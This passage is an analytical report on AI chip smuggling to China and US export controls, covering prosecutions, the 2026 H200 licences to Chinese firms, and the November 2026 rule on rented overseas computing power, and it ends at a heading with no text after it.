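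That count could be useful if someone compares it with Nvidia's sales records. For example, if Nvidia had serial numbers for 10,000 chips sold to the group and the lawyers found 9,400 of them, investigators would know which 600 chips to look for. A total alone would not reveal substituted chips. The law firm also works for the company whose chips it is counting, so investigators should repeat part of the count themselves.

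American authorities are also examining whether Chinese companies could use Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them. Counting the chips would not show who uses them.

Observers disagree about how much the listing changes. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, argues that it will barely affect Megaspeed's purchases, because BIS did not add a designation that extends the listing to more foreign-made goods, and most of Nvidia's advanced chips come from Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* replies that a separate rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made, and that BIS will now refuse Megaspeed licences by default. The reply seems right for the most advanced chips. The listing does not help find the hardware Megaspeed already has.

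Singapore's prime minister said in late November that his government was examining whether Megaspeed had broken Singaporean law, according to The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation*. In a separate case, Singapore has charged a company director and two companies over buying 917 servers in 41 transactions. Prosecutors say the buyers had reason to believe the servers were linked to the seller's crimes. This makes buyers partly responsible for a server's history, which even honest buyers cannot easily check without a register.

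### What the dollar figures count

The large sums reported in these cases are easy to misuse. Hsu's $160 million includes chips that never left the United States. Covering Katy's *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China* reports that his company bought or tried to buy $160.8 million worth of chips, paid $53 million, and, by the prosecutors' estimate, got about $50 million worth to China, less than a third of the total.

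The $2.5 billion in the Super Micro case is the value of all the servers that the Southeast Asian company bought in 2024 and 2025. According to the indictment, at least $510 million worth of them went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. More may have gone at other times, so $510 million is not an estimate for the whole scheme.

Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* reports another American case, in which Greg Lui allegedly smuggled servers worth over $300 million through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024. Prosecutors announced the charges in October 2026.

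| Case | Largest figure | What it counts | Narrower figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper | $160.8 million | Chips that Hsu's company bought or tried to buy | About $50 million reached China |
| Super Micro | $2.5 billion | All servers that one company bought in two years | At least $510 million allegedly diverted in a few weeks |
| Lui | Over $300 million | Servers allegedly smuggled | None |
| Taiwan | 130 servers | Servers sent or stopped | 74 reached China |
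| Megaspeed | $4.6 billion | Hardware imported | No diversion established |

The narrower figures for Gatekeeper and Super Micro, plus Lui's $300 million, add up to $860 million. The largest figures for the same three cases total about $3 billion. Counting all of Megaspeed's imports as smuggled raises that to about $7.6 billion, almost nine times the lowest total. These differences come from how the known cases are counted. Present evidence does not justify the $7.6 billion total, but $860 million is almost certainly too low because it leaves out Taiwan's servers and anything undetected.

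Estimates of total smuggling also depend on the method. A researcher can count documented transactions, which gives a minimum, or compare the number of chips sold with the number that appear to be in lawful use. The results can differ enormously even if both methods are done well. Suppose a manufacturer sells 1,000,000 chips in a region and researchers can account for between 700,000 and 900,000, leaving 100,000 to 300,000 missing. A modest uncertainty about the chips in use has produced a threefold range for the missing ones. Court files might document 5,000 smuggled chips, a twentieth of even the lowest estimate in that range.

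Some missing chips would also be in storage or in small data centres that the researchers overlooked. Comparing sales with use is therefore better for judging whether smuggling could be large than for proving that it is. Court cases provide detail about particular shipments, but they are less useful for measuring total smuggling because their number depends on how many investigators are looking and where. Six investigations could be the result of more smuggling or of closer government attention.

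### What happens to seized chips

The Texas prosecutors say Operation Gatekeeper led to the seizure of more than $50 million worth of chips. In Taiwan, the 56 servers stopped at the border were still on the island when prosecutors announced charges. Governments therefore hold working AI hardware and will have to decide whether to keep, return, sell or destroy it.

Such goods can get valid-looking papers without a sale, as an alleged attempt to recover some of the Gatekeeper chips shows. After finding the pallets in New Jersey, BIS detained the chips (held them without yet taking ownership) and moved them to a government-controlled building. *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), the BIS agent's statement against Yuan, describes what allegedly happened next. Unknown people telephoned the warehouse about the missing goods. The intended recipient thought an undercover agent had stolen them, and one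 member of the network offered $1 million for their release but insisted on an inspection before paying. Yuan helped to arrange six inspectors.

BIS also sent a detention notice to a man who said he was the owner's lawyer. Yuan and others then allegedly worked out a false account of who the final customer was, so that BIS would release the goods. Yuan denies the charge. If BIS had accepted the account, the chips would have gone back to their buyers, and anyone who later questioned the shipment could have been told that BIS had examined it and found nothing wrong. Releasing detained chips needs the same safeguards as an auction, as well as independent confirmation of the customer.

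The export itself is not a crime in Taiwan, so a court there may have to decide whether forgery or breach of trust is enough for the state to keep the 56 servers. If not, the servers will go back to an owner, who will need papers for them.

Seized chips lose value in storage as faster models arrive, and a criminal case can take years. An agency that waits for a final verdict may be left with hardware that few people want, but before selling early it needs to be sure it won't have to return the chips. Even a public laboratory that kept them would have to give them back if the owner won in court.

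The worry that buyers will use papers from government sales to cover smuggled chips comes from the history of timber and ivory. These chip cases do not show that happening, but they do show the conditions for it: valuable seized goods, people willing to lie to get them back, and many identical chips that a vague receipt could cover. Some of the boxes in New Jersey already carried the fake company's labels, so an inventory copied from the boxes would have described products that did not exist. To write a receipt that fits only those chips, officials would have to open the boxes and identify each chip from the hardware.

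## The 2026 licences for sales to China

The smuggled chips reached China without licences, while hundreds of thousands of chips that BIS licensed for sale there in 2026 were not shipped for months. On 8 December 2025 President Trump had announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the money. BIS put the policy into a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026.

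### What the exporter has to certify

Under the rule, BIS reviews licence applications for the H200, AMD's similar MI325X and weaker chips case by case instead of presuming refusal, but only for exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. If a Chinese company wants the same chip for a data centre in Malaysia, BIS still presumes refusal.

The chips come from Taiwan, so they have to pass through the United States on their way to China. *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (The Business Times, 2026), a New York Times report, explains that this lets the US government collect its share as a tariff. The detour also helps with tracing, because each shipment should leave a US import entry and an export declaration.

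To qualify for case-by-case review, the exporter must give BIS statements and supporting data. Most of the records that could prove the statements belong to the exporter or its Chinese customer.

| What the exporter certifies or provides | Who holds the proof |
|---|---|
| Number of these chips shipped to US customers | The exporter |
| Sales to China will not delay US orders or use factory capacity that US buyers need | The exporter and the chip factory |
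| Exports to China and Macau stay within 50% of US shipments | The exporter, and US customs for the exports |
| No military user will receive the chips or use them remotely | The Chinese buyer and its customers |
| The buyer checks its customers and protects its building | The Chinese buyer |
| Nobody will pass models trained on the chips to undisclosed users | The Chinese buyer and its customers |
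| A laboratory will test every shipment in the United States | The laboratory |

An exporter that does not yet have the certification can promise to submit it before export. Only the laboratory's certificate has to come from an independent party. The laboratory must have no stake in the sale beyond its fee, it chooses its own sample, and BIS can disqualify it at any time. BIS says it will "routinely confirm" the relevant parts of the other statements by any method it thinks appropriate, but gives no timetable.

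The condition on trained models is probably the hardest to check. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are stored in a file that anyone who has it can copy. Even a perfect record of the chips would not show that someone had copied it.

### Half of American sales

The 50% limit is meant to keep China's supply of a chip well below America's:

computing power exported to China and Macau ≤ 50% of computing power shipped to US customers for use in the United States

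The count starts when the chip first goes on sale to American customers and stops at the date of the licence application. The regulation uses aggregate TPP, while BIS refers to the amount of product shipped in its explanation of the rule. The two methods give the same result for a single model because every chip of that model has the same TPP.

Suppose Nvidia has shipped 1,200,000 H200s to American customers and 150,000 to China:

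US shipments: 1,200,000 × 15,832 = 18,998,400,000 TPP

Limit for China and Macau: half of that, 9,499,200,000 TPP, or 600,000 chips

Room left: 600,000 − 150,000 = 450,000 chips

If Nvidia now applied on the same day for three licences of 250,000 chips each, any one of them would fit, but all three would bring exports to 900,000. The regulation does not specify whether BIS should count approved chips that have not shipped. BIS handles all three applications and could add them up. The answer mattered a great deal in the spring of 2026, because BIS had approved hundreds of thousands of chips while exports were still at or near zero.

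Smuggling distorts the calculation further. If smugglers like those in Operation Gatekeeper had sent 10,000 of the 1,200,000 American chips in the example to China, the true American total would be 1,190,000 and the limit 595,000. China would already have 160,000, leaving room for 435,000 more. An honest exporter would still report 450,000, because it recorded the smuggled chips as American sales.

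The rule requires this evidence when the exporter applies, not each time it ships. An outsider cannot repeat the check without the American sales figure for each model, which the exporter gives to the government. Nvidia and AMD would need combined American shipments of at least 1,759,736 chips for all the chips in the licences described below to reach China within the limit. Even that total would not show whether each model met its own limit.

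### The committee's list

Licence applications are normally confidential. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives this data to the head of a responsible committee on request, according to its *Information to Accompany House Foreign Affairs Committee document* (2023), published with an earlier release about Chinese companies. On 19 November 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published the data on AI chips for China. According to Freedom Bunker's blog post *Revealed* (2026), he used a legal power to do so when secrecy would be against the national interest.

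The data cover applications from December 2025 to May 2026. Companies asked to export 3,444,160 chips, and by 11 May BIS had approved 879,868 of them (25.5%) in 21 applications. Some of the applications for the other 2.56 million may have been pending rather than refused.

Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) gives totals for four of the recipients, and Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026) gives several individual entries. Together, these totals and entries account for about 60% of the approved chips.

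| Recipient, with subsidiaries | Chips approved | Supplier, where reported |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | Half Nvidia, half AMD |
| ByteDance | About 150,000 | Half Nvidia, half AMD |
| Didi | 99,780 | 24,780 Nvidia, 75,000 AMD |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | Nvidia |
| Baidu | 43,000 | |
| BYD | 4,000 | |
| All others | About 358,000 | |

The figure of 75,000 recurs because BIS apparently capped the number of chips each customer could buy. PC Gamer's *China reportedly approves imports of Nvidia's H200 GPU* (2026) described a possible cap of 75,000 chips in March, with Nvidia's and AMD's counted together. Tencent got twice that, half of it from AMD through a subsidiary, Orient Power. BIS may have applied the cap to each supplier separately, or treated the subsidiary as a separate customer. In the second case, a company could raise its cap by applying through a subsidiary, which BIS's abandoned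 exception for small orders did not allow.

Critics focused on the recipients. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, which together received approval for 272,000 chips (31% of the total), are all on a Pentagon list of companies it accuses of aiding China's military. Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that Tencent had been on the list since January 2025. The Pentagon briefly added the other three in February 2026, withdrew that version, and listed them again in June, after BIS had approved the licences. The Pentagon's list is not itself an export ban, and BIS's rule uses its own definition of a military end user. The approval for Tencent therefore doesn't prove that BIS broke its rule, but BIS should explain how it concluded that the company fell outside the definition.

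The data are good evidence of what companies asked for and what BIS allowed, but much weaker evidence of where the chips are. The entries that Hindustan Times describes had the status "not shipped". The table stops at 11 May, so it cannot include later approvals or any shipments made in the six months before its publication. Bloomberg's *Huawei and SMIC Scored Billions in U.S. Licenses, Lawmakers Say* quotes BIS making a similar objection to a release in 2021, when it warned against drawing conclusions about exports from approved licences.

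### From approval to delivery

A Chinese buyer needs permission from both the American and Chinese governments. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, must approve each purchase and let almost nothing in for months. Consistent with this, Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reports that a Commerce Department official said in February that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China. By May about ten Chinese companies had American permission, but Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* says none had received a chip.

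In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House committee that shipments had begun but were "very few", according to The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s. Their combined total was 13% of the 150,000 chips that BIS had approved for the two companies from Nvidia alone.

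Sales then grew. *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (Mathur, 2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed products from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, to China in the quarter ending 25 October. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them but gave no reason.

So the statement that the table's chips had not shipped was already out of date when the committee published it. Even if Nvidia has stopped shipping, some chips may already have arrived. The number of chips cannot be calculated from the $2.4 billion because Nvidia did not say how much of it came from H200s. A precise count would require matching each licence with its export declarations.

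Even an exported chip may not have reached its user. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) cites Reuters' figure of about 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong awaiting entry to mainland China. If all of Nvidia's $2.4 billion had come from those chips, each would have sold for $4,000, which is implausibly low, so Nvidia had probably not sold most of them. Tom's Hardware had reported in August that the company was holding about 500,000 H200s built largely for Chinese customers.

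Beijing wanted buyers to keep most of their licensed chips in Hong Kong, but the city cannot run that many. Tom's Hardware calculated that 500,000 H200s would need about 625 megawatts, more than the combined 581 megawatts of all the city's data centres. Warehoused chips are easier to count than those in use, but they are also easier to move.

### Two assemblers with empty offices

Some of the licences involve companies that will not use the chips. Nvidia sells processors, which another firm has to build into servers. Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* names Lenovo and Foxconn, two large manufacturers, as approved distributors. Nvidia's applications also named Maginfra and New Matrix, which are much less well known.

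Mast called both firms "fake companies" and fronts for smuggling. He said it would be a tremendous concern if BIS had approved sales through them. The Business Times reports that BIS did approve the two firms, apparently to assemble servers for other customers.

Reporters who went to New Matrix's listed address in Beijing found an empty space with wires hanging from the ceiling. The company was not in the building's directory, and the property managers had no record of it. When BIS approved New Matrix, its address was a compound where thousands of other firms were registered. Chinese corporate records connect its main owners with Wise Road, a private equity firm that the United States put on the Entity List in 2024 for helping the Chinese government acquire chip technology. Two analysts thought New Matrix might be a front for firms linked to Wise Road.

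At Maginfra's address, reporters found a small locked room with a few desks, and people working on the same floor had never seen anyone use it. Analysts believed the company was an offshoot of Inspur, a server maker on the Entity List. Maginfra and Inspur share staff and patents.

Maginfra did not answer the newspaper's questions, and the article contains no reply from New Matrix. According to *NYT*, The Insider's Russian-language summary, BIS said it checks every application carefully, and Nvidia said the sales support American jobs.

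This evidence does not show that either company smuggled chips. New firms often register at one address and work at another, and having ownership ties to a listed company is different from being listed. But a server assembler needs a workshop, and the reporters did not find one for either company. If BIS knows where the two companies planned to build servers, it could disclose the locations without revealing much about Nvidia's business.

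The rule requires the exporter to describe the ultimate consignee's customer checks and physical security. It does not require this for intermediaries such as assemblers, even though they may hold thousands of loose chips before any customer receives them.

### Following chips through an assembler

Suppose BIS licenses the export of 8,000 H200s through an assembler in Beijing, with 4,800 for customer A and 3,200 for customer B. The assembler puts eight chips in each server, so A should receive 600 servers and B 400. A year later, A has 600 and B has 375. The missing 25 servers should have contained 200 chips.

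The assembler says that those 200 chips were faulty and that it scrapped them. The American export declaration shows 8,000 chips arriving, and the customers' invoices show 975 servers leaving. These records fit the assembler's account, but they would also fit a secret sale of the 200 chips to a third company. That sale would need American permission, which BIS considers with a presumption of denial, but BIS can enforce this requirement only if someone notices the sale.

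A record of each transfer would settle most of this if it listed the serial numbers of the chips that entered the workshop, matched them to the servers that left, and gave the date and recipient of each delivery. Investigators could then look for 200 particular chips and ask for proof that the assembler had scrapped them. Without serial numbers, an assembler working under three licences could show three auditors the same 200 loose chips. The Lao timber factory with the old logs by its entrance used much the same method.

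Large assemblers probably keep such records for warranties, but the records would be in China, where an American investigator may not be able to get them. The safest course is to make regular transfer reports a condition of the licence before any chip leaves the United States. BIS may have done this in some of the 21 licences, but their full terms are not public.

### Strict conditions and limited volumes

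Nvidia says its licences came with strict conditions and limited volumes after a review of more than six months. The committee's data partly support this. BIS approved only about a quarter of the chips that companies requested, and Alibaba got 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 it wanted. *US-Exportgenehmigungen* (2026), from the news aggregator HeadTopics, reports that BIS also refused requests from ByteDance and Alibaba for more than 1.1 million chips for data centres in South-east Asia. If that is right, much of the shortfall came from BIS's existing presumption against sales to Chinese companies abroad, not from closer scrutiny of buyers inside China. Tencent, Baidu and BYD received everything they asked for.

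Kessler argued in the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology industry. The administration also maintained that Chinese companies would put less effort into matching Nvidia's chips if they could buy them. Matt Pottinger, a former White House official, called this idea a "fantasy" at a congressional hearing in January, according to BusinessWorld's *Trump’s greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers*.

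Licensed sales also help with tracing. A company that can buy chips lawfully has less reason to pay a smuggler, and BIS at least learns the buyer's name, the quantity and the intended remote users. In the Gatekeeper and Super Micro cases, prosecutors had to reconstruct such facts from bank transfers, warehouse visits and camera footage.

But the volumes were limited only compared with the requests. The 879,868 chips are more than 17 times the number of H200s that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a country such as India receive under ordinary licences over three years. Beijing's import restrictions, and later Nvidia's decision to stop, kept far more of these chips out of mainland China than the American conditions did. Most of those conditions concern what buyers do after delivery, so few have been seriously tested yet.

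## The November 2026 rule on reporting and rented computing

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reportedly refused to let ByteDance and Alibaba buy chips for data centres in South-east Asia, but a Chinese company could still rent chips there from somebody else. In November 2026 BIS brought large rentals under its licensing rules with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). This is an interim final rule, so it binds companies while BIS is still collecting comments. It took effect on 19 November, and comments close on 19 January 2027.

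National Law Review describes three ways a Chinese company that could not lawfully buy advanced chips could still get their computing power. It could rent time on them abroad, have someone divert them through a third country, or design its own chips and pay a foreign factory to make them. The rule has a measure against each, and the one aimed at factories makes it harder for them to treat a powerful chip as uncontrolled. This matters for tracing because a chip that its maker wrongly treats as uncontrolled may never appear in a licence or a report to BIS.

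### Licences for five countries

Anyone who sends advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or transfers them within one of these countries, now needs a licence. BIS chose these five countries because it considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. In the Taiwanese case, 50 of the 74 servers that prosecutors say reached China went through Indonesia.

BIS reviews these applications case by case. According to National Law Review, it considers American security, the quality of the country's own export controls, and how well its government works with BIS on enforcement. A government that can show where its chips are should therefore find it easier to get more. The Commerce Department also says it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion.

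Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) counts about 45 countries where any buyer of these chips needs a licence, up from about 40. Elsewhere, including Japan and Germany, a buyer generally needs a licence only if it has a parent company in an embargoed country or plans to rent a lot of computing power to companies from such a country. So many chips still have no licence from which to trace them.

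The rule also deletes the AI Diffusion Rule, including its country allocations and its exception for small orders. BIS can still refuse an application from Malaysia, but no published total limits its approvals. BIS kept the provision under which a controlled chip stays under American rules after someone builds it into a foreign-made server.

In March 2026, the administration was drafting a different rule for large orders, according to 3DTested's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change for CSPs*. Countries that wanted more than 200,000 chips might have had to invest in American AI data centres or give security guarantees. In H200s, that is about 3.2 billion TPP, four times the old allocation for a middle-tier country. Unlike a cap, the draft would have let sales continue past the limit if the buyer offered more in return. Officials would have needed a running total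 either way, since a country could otherwise split an order for 250,000 chips in two. The November rule has no such size tiers.

A separate rule from July 2026, which A&O Shearman cite as "Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates Under the Export Administration Regulations", gives the country easier terms. Most shipments there need a licence, which BIS presumes it will grant. No licence is needed if the ultimate consignee and all the end users are on a list of approved companies. BIS then checks the company once instead of each sale, and it will not learn how many chips arrive unless it made reporting a condition of approval. Approved companies must still follow the new rule on rented computing.

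### What the monthly report contains

In the five countries, a buyer with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States is exempt from the new licence requirement if the seller reports the sale to BIS. The report, required by section 743.10 of the export regulations, is due by the first business day of the following month. The required details, as listed by National Law Review, do not include a serial number or present location.

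| The report gives | BIS still does not know |
|---|---|
| The parties and their ultimate parents | Who rents the chips |
| The ultimate destination and any additional end users | Where the chips are now |
| The detailed control classification, product name and stock code | Which individual chips they are |
| The TPP and the quantity | How many chips the buyer still has |
| The date of the transaction | What has happened since |

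Some later transfers do produce a new report. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the exemption also covers re-exports and transfers within a country, and that whoever makes one has to report it. If an American-owned company in Malaysia resells chips to another American-owned company there, BIS should receive a report. A resale to a Malaysian-owned company needs a licence. But when a company moves chips between its own buildings, scraps them or has them stolen, there is no sale to report.

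Suppose an American-owned operator in Malaysia receives 2,000 H200s from one seller in January and 1,000 from another in March. In June it resells 500 to an American-owned company in Singapore. If everyone reports correctly, BIS can calculate that the operator should have 2,500. An inspector who counts 2,300 knows that 200 are missing, which is more than BIS could have learned before the November 2026 rule. But if 200 H200s then turn up in Shenzhen, the reports do not show whether they are the missing ones or came from the company in Singapore or an unrelated buyer.

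Adding up the reports also overstates the supply. The three reports in the example total 3,500 chips when only 3,000 exist, because the 500 resold chips are counted twice. BIS can correct this by subtracting resales, but only if every reseller files.

The Gatekeeper network allegedly bought its chips inside the United States by naming American customers, which weakens the argument that American-owned buyers are a lower risk and that a monthly total is enough for them. Sellers probably have the serial numbers already, so adding them to a report they must file anyway would take little extra work. BIS could make this change when it revises the rule after the comment period.

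Malaysia may soon have records to compare with these reports. Its trade minister said in November that data centres will have to disclose their power use and their imports of graphics processing units (GPUs, the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI), according to The Vanguard USA (2026). If American records showed 20,000 chips sent to a data centre and Malaysian records showed 18,000, officials in both countries would have reason to ask about the difference.

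Power use is a rough check on whether the chips are there. Tom's Hardware's estimate of 625 megawatts for 500,000 H200s comes to 1.25 kilowatts per chip, so 10,000 chips would need about 12.5 megawatts when running. A data centre that claims 10,000 and draws 3 megawatts may have idle chips, or it may have sold them and filled the racks with non-working copies like those in the Super Micro case. An inspector would have to visit to find out which. The minister's plan has so far been reported only in a brief news item, which doesn't mention serial numbers or resales.

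### How renting separates a chip from its user

When a tenant logs in to rented chips, no goods cross a border, so there is no customs declaration. The operator can give the same chips to a different tenant the next day.

Tenants can also rent out the chips they have rented. Suppose a Malaysian operator owns 1,000 H200s and rents them all to a cloud company in Singapore. The cloud company rents 800 of them to an AI developer in Tokyo, which uses them to train a model for a company in Shanghai. A perfect chip register would still show the same 1,000 serial numbers in the same racks, and the operator's customer list would contain only the Singapore company. The evidence that a Chinese company benefits is in the contract between the developer and the Shanghai company, and neither the operator nor the company that sold it the chips is a party to that contract.

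Section 744.24, the part of the rule on data centres, covers this arrangement if the volume is large enough. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if the supplier knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, access to more than 12 million TPP to or for certain companies. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or one of the 22 countries under a US arms embargo. The 800 chips in the example have an aggregate TPP of 12,665,600, just over the threshold.

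The words "or for" extend the rule to indirect access. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) lists three cases from BIS's explanation, in which the data centre's customer trains AI models for a Chinese company, takes part in training them, or merely provides models to such a company. The third is very broad. If the developer in Tokyo sells the same chatbot to 50 companies and one is in Shanghai, it is hard to say how much of the computing power is "for" the Shanghai company.

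BIS puts much of the burden of finding out on the seller. Before shipping, the seller must get information about the data centre's checks on its own customers, including whether anyone in an embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt first. This is a big change from the Census Bureau's example of the reseller that kept its customers secret, in which the seller only had to ask.

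The seller's file describes the tenants at the time of the sale. BIS treats a later switch from a permitted to a prohibited use as a transfer within the country, so the operator needs a licence even if the chips stay in the same racks with the same operator. The seller has to warn the buyer about this when it ships the chips. But neither the monthly report nor the seller's checks give BIS a regular list of tenants, so BIS may not learn of a change unless the operator applies for a licence or someone investigates.

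### Counting to 12 million

BIS did not translate the threshold into hardware, so National Law Review's authors estimated how many chips would exceed it.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

The number of chips that triggers the licence requirement falls as chips improve. An operator that rents 300 H200s to a Chinese company provides 4.7 million TPP and needs no licence under this test. If it replaces them with 300 B300s, it provides 16.2 million TPP and needs one. The operator therefore has to track which chip model each tenant uses as well as how many chips.

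WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold notably low, since the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a company buy more than twice as much in a year without a licence. But TPP measures speed, not the amount of computing done. A tenant who rents 700 H200s for a year stays below 12 million TPP, while one who rents 800 for a week exceeds it, although the first gets about 45 times as much computing. This makes some sense if the aim is to prevent large training runs, which need many chips at once, but it does much less to limit a tenant who uses fewer chips for longer.

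BIS adds up computing power across linked data centres, so operators cannot avoid the threshold by dividing chips between them. Data centres are linked if they are networked so that they can share work and operate as one. If a Chinese company rents 400 H200s in Malaysia and 400 in Indonesia from an operator that runs the two sites as a single system, the total is 800 and the operator needs a licence. If the sites are separate, each provides about 6.3 million TPP and the operator does not need a licence for either.

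But a tenant can divide its rentals between operators. A Chinese company that rents 700 H200s from each of five unconnected operators has 55 million TPP in total, but each operator provides only 11.1 million and wouldn't know about the other four. To discover this, someone would have to collect all five operators' customer records and add up the rentals by ultimate parent. BIS's abandoned exception for small orders at least limited each buyer's total from all sellers, even if BIS had trouble checking it.

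The rule also doesn't clearly settle whether to combine the computing power rented by several Chinese tenants in one data centre, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. If three unrelated companies each rent 400 H200s, each has about 6.3 million TPP, but together they have 19 million. Combining them would be the safer reading for an operator, though one tenant could then need a licence because of another company's rental.

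BIS also describes a second test, which it says has applied since 2023. According to Holland & Knight, BIS maintains that a sale already needed a licence if a Chinese company would use more than half of the data centre's computing power. The two tests can give opposite results:

| H200s in the data centre | Rented by a Chinese company | Share | TPP rented | More than 50%? | More than 12 million? |
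|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | 60% | 9,499,200 | Yes | No |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 20% | 31,664,000 | No | Yes |
| 2,000 | 1,500 | 75% | 23,748,000 | Yes | Yes |

An operator can pass the 50% test by adding chips for other customers. If the data centre in the top row adds 300, the Chinese company's share drops to 46%, even though the company still has the same 600 chips. The new threshold closes this loophole for large tenants.

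Neither test appears to cover data centres inside the United States. National Law Review points out that chips in an American data centre have not been exported, so the rule's wording does not cover a Chinese company that rents them there. BIS can inspect a data centre in Texas more easily than one in Malaysia, which is a reason to worry less about rentals in Texas, but the Chinese company could train the same model in either place.

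The rule also makes it easier in some cases for a Chinese company to rent chips than to buy them. BIS applies a presumption of denial if the company wants to buy the most powerful chips, such as B300s, for its own data centre in Malaysia, but it reviews large rentals of the same chips there case by case. This is defensible because an operator can cut off a tenant, while a chip is hard to take back once sold, but the approach works only if the operator knows who the tenant is.

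### Recommender systems

No licence is needed if the Chinese company uses the computing power only for a commercial recommender system, such as software that picks the next video on a social media site or suggests products in an online shop. BIS says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The system must be designed and used exclusively to rank, filter or suggest things. Software that generates text, images, audio, video or programs does not qualify. The supplier must file information with BIS to use the exclusion.

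The exclusion is hard to check because the same chips can run either kind of software. A tenant could rank videos during the day and train a language model at night, and no record of the chips' identity or location would reveal it. An online shop that starts using its rented chips to write product descriptions would also lose the exclusion, perhaps without realising it. An inspector would need records of the programs that ran on the chips, and companies have good commercial reasons to keep those private. BIS could instead have required licences for ordinary shopping and video services, but officials would then have spent time on applications that it considers harmless.

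### Ninety days for existing tenants

Data centres that were providing a "significant volume" of computing power to such companies before the rule was published must get a licence within 90 days to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calculate the deadline as 17 February 2027 and stress that the operator must have the licence by then, not just have applied for it. BIS took more than six months to review Nvidia's sales to China, so an operator that applies promptly could easily still be waiting at the deadline.

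BIS does not define "significant volume", though A&O Shearman think it may be reasonable to read it as more than 12 million TPP. BIS also does not describe the "future export restrictions" that operators face if they miss the deadline. Legal 500 notes that the rule does not settle what happens to operators that have applied but not received a reply. On 1 December, about eleven weeks before the deadline, Holland & Knight were still describing the rule as BIS had published it, so these questions remained open.

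These applications could be the most useful part of the rule for tracing. To apply, an operator has to identify its Chinese customers and estimate how much computing power they use, which may give BIS its first broad view of the rental market. But operators that fear a refusal have a reason to understate that use, or to end the contract and let another company supply the same customer.

### The dispute over BIS's authority

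BIS controls exports of goods, software and technology. Renting out a computer is a service, and BIS used to treat it differently. WilmerHale quotes earlier BIS guidance that providing computing capacity "would not be subject to the EAR" (the Export Administration Regulations), because the provider does not send the user any goods, software or technology.

BIS now says it is still regulating the chips. A seller has to apply for a licence because of what the buyer will do with them, which is an ordinary kind of export control, and BIS calls the new requirement a "logical extension" of the existing ones. It argues that a Chinese company that may not buy 1,000 chips should not get the same computing power by using chips in someone else's building. To support its claim about 2023, BIS cites that year's rule, which required a licence for exports "for an entity" with its headquarters in an embargoed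 country. In BIS's view, a sale to a Malaysian operator can be "for" a Chinese company that will be the operator's main tenant.

Critics can reasonably reply that BIS itself seemed to think it needed a new law. It supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to let the government control access to chips through cloud services. The House of Representatives passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it has not become law. WilmerHale say it is unclear whether BIS has authority for every part of the rule. BIS's support for the bill doesn't prove that it lacked the power, since it may have wanted Congress to remove any doubt. Still, a court could ask why BIS needed the bill if it had been able to restrict these rentals since 2023.

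The case for BIS's authority is strongest for new shipments, where a chip crosses a border and the seller knows who will use it. It is weaker when the chips have been in Malaysia for two years and only the tenant changes, because BIS must then call the change a transfer even though the operator and the building stay the same. The 90-day requirement may be the hardest to defend, since it applies to tenants who were there before the rule existed. WilmerHale note that BIS does not identify which prohibition those licences would lift. The D.C. Circuit's ruling against QR codes on refrigerant containers suggests that a court might also rule against BIS.

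Morrison Foerster call BIS's claims about past rentals contestable, but BIS says that companies that broke the 2023 rule, as BIS now interprets it, should report themselves. Crowell & Moring date that rule's licence requirement to 17 November 2023, so three years of contracts could be in question. To know whether it has anything to report, a company would need to know what share of each data centre its Chinese tenants were using, and when. It should still have the contracts, but a contract for "up to 1,000 chips" does not show how many the tenant used, and an operator that thought the rentals were lawful had little reason to keep the usage logs.

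## Ways to identify and locate chips after delivery

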